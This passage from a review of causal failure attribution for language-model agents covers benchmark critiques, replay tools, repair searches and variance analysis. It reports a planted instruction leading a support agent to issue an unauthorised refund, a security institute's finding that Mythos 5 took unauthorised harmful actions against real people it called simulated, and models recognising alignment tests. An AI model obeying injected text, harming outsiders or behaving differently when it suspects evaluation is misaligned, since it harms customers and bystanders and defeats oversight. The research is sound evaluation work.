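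A more basic problem is that each run contains too little data. An independence test needs many values of each variable, but a run gives one value per feature at each step. Pooling the runs of Who&When would mean treating step 3 of one team as comparable to step 3 of another team with different roles and a different question. Every run in the benchmark also failed, and because the outcome never varies, no regression on these runs can estimate how much a step affects failure. The variation must come from another source, such as the labels, an intermediate score or the simulated corrections, and the ranking can support causal claims only as far as that source does.

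### Arrows that point backwards

Ma and colleagues justify the reversed arrows with an example. Agent A collects data and passes it to agent B for analysis. If the data is incomplete, B's analysis fails because A performed poorly. They conclude that performance effects run opposite to the flow of data.

In their own example, both run from A to B. Reversing the arrow makes B's performance a cause of A's, although A had finished before B began. Under the reversed graph, a better analyst would improve data that a colleague has already collected. The reversal also fits badly with the effect ranking, because if every arrow between steps pointed backwards, an early step would have no path through the later steps to the outcome, and its score could reflect only a direct effect.

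Yet without the reversal, the method lost 7.8 points of agent accuracy and 8.1 points of step accuracy on the algorithm-built teams. Reversed arrows may help because they guide the search. Following them from the failure leads back to the steps that fed into it, and the labelled mistake tends to be among those steps because the labels usually mark the earliest decisive mistake. An analyst can search in that direction without claiming that the future affects the past. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule requires a graph without loops and has limits when agents give each other feedback or fail jointly.

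### How much comes from causal discovery

To see what each component contributes, Ma and colleagues removed them one at a time, again on the algorithm-built teams:

| Component removed | Step accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | – |
| Context conditioning | 22.3% | 13.9 |
| Shapley shares | 24.5% | 11.7 |
| Reversed arrows | 28.1% | 8.1 |
| Simulated corrections | 30.4% | 5.8 |

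The losses add up to 39.5 points, more than the full method's accuracy, so they can't be separate contributions to the total. Removing the context vector caused the largest loss and left the method slightly below the step-by-step prompt. Ma and colleagues see this as confirmation that the vector deals with confounding and with behaviour that changes during a run. But a learned summary of the task and the run would help almost any program guess where the mistake is. A program might learn, for instance, that mistakes in spreadsheet questions usually come early.

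None of these variants removes the causal discovery itself (the independence tests and the orientation of the links), so the share of the gain that comes from it is unknown. A useful comparison would train an ordinary classifier on the same features, context vector and labels. If it also reached about 36%, the causal graph would be adding nothing.

Ma and colleagues used 80% of the runs for training, while the prompting methods had no training. This difference matters because a trained method can learn where the labelled step usually falls without learning anything about causes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of that step as the main confounder in tests of this kind, and therefore reports accuracy as a gain over a baseline that uses position alone. Ma and colleagues' comparison has no such baseline.

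The evidence for any gain is also weak. The split leaves 10% of the benchmark for testing, or about 18 runs, of which perhaps 6 come from Magentic-One. Samples this small would give standard errors of around 13 points for the algorithm-built teams and 16 for Magentic-One, both larger than the gains over the best prompt. Ma and colleagues report that their key improvements are statistically significant, but their figures for the prompting methods match, to the last decimal place, those Zhang and colleagues published for the whole benchmark. Either the methods were scored on different runs, or the new method's score includes runs it had trained on.

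Ma and colleagues got more encouraging results from a repair experiment. They took 50 failed runs, had GPT-4o rewrite the faulty instruction based on their method's diagnosis, and ran the task again from that step. In one case, the repair narrowed a request for Oscar-winning films to those of 2023. The teams succeeded in 37.8% of cases, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random change. The diagnosis and the rewriting together clearly helped. But GPT-4o might improve many instructions if told they were ambiguous, so the experiment should also have tested repairs at steps chosen by a simple prompt.

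### What works best in late 2026

The most accurate methods of late 2026 read the content of the log, and none of those below uses time-series causal discovery. The overall figures weight the two groups of runs by their size:

| Method | Algorithm-built teams | Magentic-One | Overall | How it chooses the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (2025) | 36.2% | 18.2% | 30.5% | Independence tests, trained features, simulated corrections |
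| *ReCast* (2026) | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% | Learned representations of steps |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA* | 53.2% | 22.4% | 43.5% | Language-model judgement |
| Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43.5% | A language model's internal activity |
| Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA* | – | – | 52.7% | Language-model judgement |

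The test conditions differ too much to rank the methods exactly. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half the runs and didn't give their method the correct answers, while Wang and colleagues' method uses them. Better language models also explain part of the progress since 2025. When Deng and colleagues ran the simple binary-search prompt with Qwen3.8-Max, a recent model, it found the right step in 37.5% of runs, higher than the overall figure for Ma and colleagues.

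An example from Deng and colleagues shows why reading the logs works. A team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out and included the one ranked below it, so the team answered five instead of six. Their method uses a language model to work out which steps use information from which others. It then compares the retrieved ranking with the second agent's version and correctly identifies step 16 as the source of the error. Transfer entropy would be useless here because the ranking appears only once. One occurrence is enough for the language model because it can interpret a top-ten list.

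Two of these methods also draw graphs, but they don't infer the links from statistical dependence across many observations. Wang and colleagues ask a language model whether an earlier step was necessary for a later one and whether it was sufficient, and they draw an arrow only if it was both. They call the result "causal-inspired", which seems fair. The rule would miss causes that work only in combination. If a customer's loss required both a broken tool and a careless agent, neither would get an arrow to the loss, because neither was sufficient by itself.

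Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues address the problem that a mistake's consequences often look worse than the mistake itself. A plausible but wrong tool argument may be followed by a string of error messages, and a method that scores each step separately will pick the last retry as the mistake. Their method feeds the log to a language model and scores each step by how abnormal the model's internal representation of it is. It then passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps that the model paid most attention to while reading it. This attention reflects how the model reading the log uses the text. That model need not be the one that ran the agents, so its attention is only indirect evidence of what influenced them.

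Planted errors are easier to find. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains runs with deliberately inserted mistakes, so their locations are known. Deng and colleagues' method found 80.3% of them in 300 text-based runs, and the all-at-once prompt found 69.7% with the same model. On the original benchmark, that prompt and model found only 17.9%.

Some methods, such as *DoVer*, re-execute a run to check a suspected cause. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) sorts failure attribution into four types, none of which is time-series discovery: comparing patterns in successful and failed runs, reasoning with a language model, fine-tuning a model for the task, and intervening.

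### Transfer entropy for messages, memory and tools

Researchers have adapted transfer entropy itself to language-model agents, mainly to measure how agents affect each other. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, describe a monitor that does this while a team is running. It keeps separate scores for four channels: messages, shared memory, tool use and execution, which covers things like running time and error reports. For each pair of agents and each channel, the score is

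I(source's signal now ; target's signal now | target's past in that channel)

The signals have to be numbers, so the monitor converts each text into a short vector that reflects its content. If an agent sends several messages to the same colleague in one turn, the monitor averages their vectors. It represents the target's past as a running average that gives recent turns the most weight. To keep the calculation fast, the monitor replaces values with their ranks and calculates the score from the covariances between the ranks, as if the ranked data were Gaussian. This makes the score close to a Granger comparison on transformed data.

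Venkatesh and colleagues use "causal influence" to mean directed predictive dependence, given the target's history, and say that the monitor doesn't intervene on the agents. The direction of influence comes largely from the log, which records who sent each message to whom. The score compares signals from the same turn, so time order alone wouldn't establish that direction. Conditioning on the target's past should remove some of the effect of instructions that both agents share, but it can't remove the effect of a new instruction that reaches both in the same turn.

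*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) avoids reducing texts to short vectors by using a language model, which assigns a probability to any text given what came before. The method computes the probability of a speaker's next utterance twice, once with the full preceding conversation and once with the other speaker's words hidden. If the probability is 1/4 with those words and 1/16 without them, the words provided 2 bits of information about the utterance. Because the language model has already learned patterns of conversation, a single exchange gives an estimate, whereas estimating the probabilities by counting would need thousands of repetitions.

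Goodall and colleagues applied the measure to 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. It averaged 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word) from persuader to listener, and 0.05 in the other direction. It was lower when persuaders told personal stories. They stress that this doesn't mean stories are unpersuasive, since the measure concerns how predictable the reply is, not whether the listener donates. They add that a causal reading would need the same assumptions as Granger causality, including stationarity and no hidden confounders.

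A language-model agent makes one of those assumptions easier to meet. If an analyst computes the probabilities with the agent's own model and settings, they can delete a message from the agent's context and recompute the probability of the action it took next. This intervenes on the agent's input, so the change in probability is the message's actual effect on that choice. But the method measures only the environment's influence on the agent. The model's probabilities don't show how an upgrade call changes a reservation, because that depends on the airline's software.

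## Replaying runs and randomising actions

Deleting a message from an agent's context shows how the message affected the agent's choice. Learning how the choice affected the outcome requires changing the choice and letting the environment respond. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool that does this for language-model agents.

In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call sends the money, but it only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

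To find the step that caused a failure, the tool does the following:

1. Record the exact context, action and tool result at every step, and apply a rule that scores how badly the run ended.
2. Pick a step and restore the context the agent had there, leaving all earlier actions as they were.
3. Have the same model choose again from that context.
4. Let the agent continue to the end, making its later choices afresh.
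5. Repeat this many times, and compare the share of bad endings with the original run, with a confidence interval.
6. Do the same for the other steps.

Redrawing a choice from the same policy does not change the agent. If 70% of the replays from a given step in a failed run end well, the agent could easily have avoided the failure from that step.

The tool can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier context, or switch to another model from a chosen step onwards. With the airline's broken upgrade tool, an analyst could replace the misleading result with an error message to see whether that would have saved the customer. Switching models at that point would show whether another agent would have noticed the word "economy".

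### When later steps change too

Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose that the support agent, having read the planted instruction, decides on a refund 30% of the time and always carries out its decision. In a run that ended in a refund, redrawing the order lookup leads to a refund in only 30% of replays, because the agent makes its decision again afterwards. Redrawing the decision itself also gives 30%. Both steps therefore seem to raise the chance of a refund by 70 points, although the lookup did not affect it. Redrawing the tool call still gives a refund every time.

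Shah solves this by blaming the "point of commitment", the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here, that step is the decision, the last point where choosing again could have prevented the failure.

This rule finds the agent's last chance to avoid the failure, which may not be its worst mistake. Suppose the agent also has a 5% chance of noticing the problem and cancelling the refund while it writes the confirmation. With 20 replays per step, an analyst would usually miss this and blame the decision, but with 200 they would usually detect it and blame the confirmation. The answer can therefore depend on how many replays the analyst runs.

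Redrawing, like the calculation of skill and luck, misses any mistake that the agent makes every time, because the agent repeats it in every replay. To detect such a mistake, the analyst has to force a different action or use a different model.

Shah's tool calculates Shapley shares for failures that need two steps to go wrong. Shah tested it on an artificial run that fails only if its first two steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The run therefore always fails if both original steps are kept, fails 30% of the time if one is redrawn, and fails 9% of the time if both are redrawn. Together, the two mistakes raise the chance of failure by 91 percentage points.

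Setting one step to its bad value before the other raises the chance from 0.09 to 0.30, a gain of 0.21. Setting it after the other raises the chance from 0.30 to 1, a gain of 0.70. The two gains average 0.455, so each step should get half of the total gain of 0.91. The tool's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and about zero for a third step that had no effect. Redrawing one step at a time would give 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, which add up to 1.61, far more than the total gain.

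Interactions like this seem to be common in teams of agents. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduced realistic errors into the plans and designs that coding agents pass to each other. In 78.8% of cases, the choice of programming language affected the correctness of the final code only when the researchers also changed something else.

Shapley shares have a practical drawback for agents, because calculating them sometimes means keeping a later action after an earlier one has changed. If the support agent decides against a refund in a replay, the tool may still have to force the refund call. The shares then depend partly on a run that the agent might never produce.

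Shah's other test used an artificial three-step run with a decisive middle step, which the tool identified. These tests show that the arithmetic works when the answer is known, but not how the tool would perform on a real agent's run of fifty steps, where each replay takes a lot of compute and many steps may have small effects.

### Searching for a repair

Another approach is to look for a small change that would have prevented the failure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three minor corrections to each step of a failed run. If any correction turns the failure into a success, the step counts as responsible, and the method keeps the successful correction that changes the fewest words. This compares the agent's action with a better one rather than with its usual behaviour, so it can find mistakes the agent makes every time.

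The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across tests of arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing. On programming problems it repaired 41.2%. Asking the model to revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of these, but with larger edits. Revising the whole answer is better if the only goal is a working program, but the small repairs are more useful for finding where the run went wrong.

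The evidence is weaker for the search and browsing tasks because the researchers didn't run the repaired versions. Instead, a language model judged whether they would have succeeded. The researchers checked 30 of these repairs by hand for each of the two tests and put the judge's precision at 90.9% and 86.2%. The model that proposed the repairs was also given the correct answer and told not to use it directly. Results fell by 21 points on the web-search test and 6 on the medical one when the answer was hidden, so some of the repairs probably depended on it.

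Even a real success doesn't prove that the original step was a mistake. An agent can often make up for an earlier error by adding a check to a later step that was reasonable. Chance can also produce apparent repairs. Suppose a failed run would succeed 20% of the time if the agent reran it from the same step. The probability that at least one of three meaningless edits is followed by success is then 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and any such success would make the step count as responsible.

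The remedy is to replay the original action as well and compare the success rates. Even without that comparison, a very high repair rate is more convincing than a lower one. Lyu and colleagues attributed 83 failed runs of a coding team to flawed intermediate outputs. When they corrected those outputs by hand and ran the system again, 78 of the runs succeeded.

### The cost of a reliable answer

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang of Who&When) tested whether repeating a replay gives the same result. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and it did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

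Zhang selected four turns from each of 43 runs, 172 in total. At each turn, Zhang restored the run and had the agent take either its original action or one of four alternatives. The agent then continued to the end of the run 16 times for each action. Zhang repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds, giving 172 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations. The effect of a turn was the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the four alternatives.

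The effects estimated from the two sets of replays had a Pearson correlation of 0.736, which measures how closely they follow a straight line. Their Spearman correlation, which compares only how the turns rank by estimated effect, was 0.330. This is probably because a few turns had large effects in both sets, while most had effects near zero and their order was largely noise. Increasing the number of continuations per action in the first set from one to 16 raised the Pearson correlation from 0.236 to 0.736, but the Spearman correlation only from 0.236 to 0.330.

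The order was more consistent within single runs, which is what matters for deciding which step of a run to blame. The median Spearman correlation within a run was 0.600 across 29 of the 43 runs. The correlation was undefined for the other 14 because at least one set of replays gave the same effect at all four turns.

Even after 80 continuations, the replays usually didn't show whether the agent's action at a given turn had helped, hurt or made no difference. In the second set, only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero, and the median confidence interval was 0.589 wide. With an interval that wide, an estimated effect of 0.1 could be anything from about −0.2 to 0.4. Zhang's intervals are cautious because they have to hold for all five actions at once, so a less strict method would find more effects, but they make no allowance for testing 172 turns.

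Detecting a small difference between two actions takes many replays. Suppose a run succeeds 50% of the time after one action and 40% after another. By a standard calculation, an analyst needs about 390 continuations after each action to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If the rates are 50% and 30%, about 90 after each are enough. Testing every step of a thirty-step run for the smaller difference would take about 23,000 continuations, nearly as many as in Zhang's whole experiment.

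That experiment took 28 hours on one graphics processor and produced 82 million tokens, or about 3,000 per continuation. This is practical for a small model on short tasks, but replaying every step hundreds of times would take too much computation for an agent that works for hours on each task. A developer could instead replay every step a few times and then study the steps with the largest estimated effects. The second stage should use new replays, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large.

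Zhang used the two sets of replays to test repairs on 30 failed runs. In each run, Zhang picked the turn where the agent had been least confident, used the first set to choose the best alternative action there, and measured its success in the second. The alternative succeeded 10.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the original action. But alternatives chosen the same way at random turns succeeded 6.9% of the time. The 3.3-point difference between the least confident turns and random ones could easily be chance, as its interval runs from −2.1 to 13.3. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right step, unless repairs there succeed more often than repairs at random steps.

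### Estimating effects from recorded probabilities

A log can provide some of the same information without any replays if it records how likely the agent was to take each action. In the simplest case, the context is the same in every run. Suppose an agent has handled the same request 100 times from an identical starting point, choosing action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1:

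| Action | Times chosen | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 72 | 0.8 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |

The estimated effect of choosing A instead of B is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Because the context was the same, the comparison is as good as an experiment. The standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/90 + 0.4 × 0.6/10) ≈ 0.16

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.71. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ten runs with action B. If the agent had chosen each action 50 times, with the same success rates, the standard error would be 0.09.

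Recorded probabilities are most useful when contexts differ. Suppose an agent handles 100 simple requests and 100 difficult ones, and chooses B more often for the difficult ones:

| Requests | Probability of B | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.1 | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| Difficult | 0.5 | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The choice of action makes no difference here, since both succeed 90% of the time on simple requests and 40% on difficult ones. But in the pooled log, A succeeds 72% of the time and B 48%. To correct this, the analyst divides each success by the probability of the action the agent took:

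A: (81/0.9 + 20/0.5)/200 = 0.65

B: (9/0.1 + 20/0.5)/200 = 0.65

The estimated effect is now zero, which is correct. The analyst used the recorded probabilities in place of the context, and so didn't need to know which requests were difficult.

The method works badly for rare actions. If the agent had a 0.1% chance of taking an action, a single success with it counts as a thousand, so the estimate may depend on one or two runs. The method can't evaluate an action that the agent never takes.

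Long runs make this much worse if the analyst wants to evaluate a whole policy. Suppose an agent chooses between two options with equal probability at each step, and the analyst wants to know how an agent that always picks the first option would do. Only one logged run in 1,024 will match the new policy after 10 steps, and about one in a million after 20.

When contexts never repeat, the weights give a correct average effect over many contexts, but not the effect in any one of them. An airline could learn whether rereading the reservation after an upgrade helps on average, but not whether it would have helped a particular customer.

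It can also be hard to determine the probability of a language model's action. The model often writes out its reasoning before it calls a tool. By the end of that text the call may be almost certain, so its recorded probability will be close to 1 even if the model could easily have reasoned its way to a different action. An analyst can avoid this by running the model a hundred times from the context before the reasoning and counting how often it makes each tool call. This requires many model runs but doesn't involve the environment.

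Developers can also randomise actions. An airline might have its agent reread the reservation after a random half of upgrades, and record which half. This doesn't require restoring an earlier state, and unrecorded influences can't bias the result. The airline should only randomise between options it finds acceptable, which rules out cancelling random bookings, for example. The result is evidence for the average claim, that rereading helps in general.

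### Detecting where an agent has influence

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned model of the environment to ask when an agent could affect an object at all. A robot arm, for instance, can move an object on a table only when it is close enough to touch it. Their measure is

C(s) = I(action ; object's next state | current state = s)

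To calculate it, they train a neural network to predict the object's next state from the current state and the action. They then take one state, draw 64 random actions, and measure how much the resulting predictions differ from their average. If the arm is far from the object, the predictions are all the same and the measure is zero.

Seitzer and colleagues describe this measure as similar to transfer entropy over a single step. But it conditions on the full state of the world, where transfer entropy uses only the outcome's own past, and it is calculated for random actions instead of the agent's own. A steady controller, whose transfer entropy can be zero, could therefore still get a high score. The network needs training data that includes other actions, since otherwise its predictions of their effects would be guesses.

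In a simulated task where an arm picks up and places an object, the method had a 97% chance of ranking a state where the arm had influence above a state where it had none, compared with 79% for a simple rule based on physical contact. These figures rely on approximate labels, based on how far the arm can move in one step. Rewarding a learning agent for reaching states with influence also helped it get to a 60% success rate about four times faster.

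The method depends on several conditions:

- The analyst must observe the full state, so that no hidden driver affects both the action and the object.
- Someone must already have divided the state into separate objects.
- The training data must cover the actions the analyst wants to consider.
- The network must predict well. The researchers found that networks sometimes failed to learn the connection between an action and an object.

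These conditions are much easier to meet in a robot simulator than at an airline, where the state includes the customer's intentions and the condition of every connected system.

The measure also describes the situation rather than the individual action. If an arm could touch an object but moves away from it, the measure still shows influence, because a different action would have moved the object. For attribution, the measure is most useful for ruling out effects. If no available action could have changed the reservation in the next step, the agent's choice at that moment can't have changed it directly. The choice may still have changed it indirectly, but Seitzer and colleagues leave indirect effects to future work.

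### Varying the environment

Replaying an agent with different actions shows what the agent could have changed. Showing what was due to the environment requires changing the environment too. The simplest way is to run every agent in every environment. Suppose an airline tests a careful and a careless agent with a working and a broken upgrade tool. A run succeeds if the customer gets the right seat or isn't charged for the wrong one:

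| | Working tool | Broken tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Careless agent | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 90% | 45% | 67.5% |

The variance in success has four parts. Each agent's average differs from the overall average by 17.5 points, which contributes 0.175², or 0.031. Each tool's average differs from it by 22.5 points, which contributes 0.051. Carelessness does harm only when the tool is broken, and this interaction between agent and tool contributes another 0.031. The remaining 0.108 comes from chance differences between runs of the same agent with the same tool.

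The agent accounts for 14% of the total variance, the tool for 23%, their interaction for 14% and chance for 49%. Reporting the interaction separately avoids having to assign it to the agent or the tool.

These shares depend on how often each situation occurs. The calculation gave the two tools equal weight. If only one tool in twenty is broken, the agent's share falls from 14% to about 0.3%, although both agents behave as before. The original table is more informative than the shares because it shows that replacing the careless agent would raise the success rate by 70 points when the tool is broken and not at all when it works.

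*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) used a similar design. The study put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to people outside the exercise. The rates ranged from 0% for two models to 60% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. All the models faced the same scenarios, so differences in the scenarios can't explain the gap.

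The institute also replayed a real incident from July, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions against people who weren't part of a test. During the run, the model had described these people as simulated. To see whether better information would have made a difference, the researchers resumed the run from a summary of its earlier steps, to which they added up to 16 statements. These indicated, for example, that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the test. The replays used simulated tool responses, so no action reached the internet.

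Mythos 5 continued in every replay the researchers observed, even when they added all 16 statements. Yet the more statements they added, the more often it answered, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to continue, it stopped in 22 of 25 replays. A lack of information about the person therefore probably didn't cause the behaviour. The original log couldn't have shown this, because it contained only one version of the facts.

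The same approach can reveal how an agent uses its memory. In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained five pairs of memory systems. The two systems in each pair led to identical decisions on the original records. The researchers then moved whole records to new positions without changing their contents. In each pair, one system still led to the same decisions as before, while the other changed between 54% and 80% of them.

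### Limits of replay

A replay is rarely an exact copy of the original run. Shah notes that companies' hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. This happens because rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is processing. Shah's tool therefore reports how often the replayed actions match the originals. A model on a local machine, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, matched the original actions exactly. Zhang's model also ran on the researcher's own system with fixed seeds, but it processed several requests together and its random runs were not exactly reproducible.

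An analyst can still estimate averages despite this variation, as long as they measure it. Xu and colleagues call the model twice in each condition and subtract the disagreement within conditions from the disagreement between them. If two calls with the same input lead to different actions 20% of the time, and calls with the original and edited inputs do so 35% of the time, the edit accounts for 15 of the 35 percentage points.

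The variation is a more serious problem for the single-case claim, which holds the random draws fixed, because Shah's tool makes new draws for every later step. Using the same random numbers in both versions would help, but Shah points out that this is hard once the two contexts have diverged. Replays of a language-model agent therefore mostly show how likely a different choice was to prevent a failure, not whether it would have prevented the failure in that run.

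Many environments can't be restored to an earlier state. The airline benchmark's simulated customer and database can restart from any point, but a real customer would remember the first conversation. Prices, web pages and other people's behaviour will also have changed by the time anyone replays the run, and the provider may have withdrawn the version of the model that the agent used.

An analyst can simulate whatever is missing, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is, and agents may notice that it isn't real. In the institute's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the researchers excluded this model from their analysis of the July incident for similar reasons. Anthropic's newer models took fewer unauthorised actions than Mythos 5, but they also recognised alignment tests much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues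 couldn't say whether the newer models were really better behaved.

Replays on a live system can also do harm. Repeating a refund 16 times could pay the customer 16 times, and trying alternative actions on a production database could delete real bookings. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools for this reason, and tools with real side effects are outside the method's scope. A developer can make replays safer by pointing the tools at a copy of the database and blocking outgoing messages. For every run, the developer then has to save the database as it was at each step, along with the agent's full context and the model and tool versions, because no one knows in advance which runs will fail.
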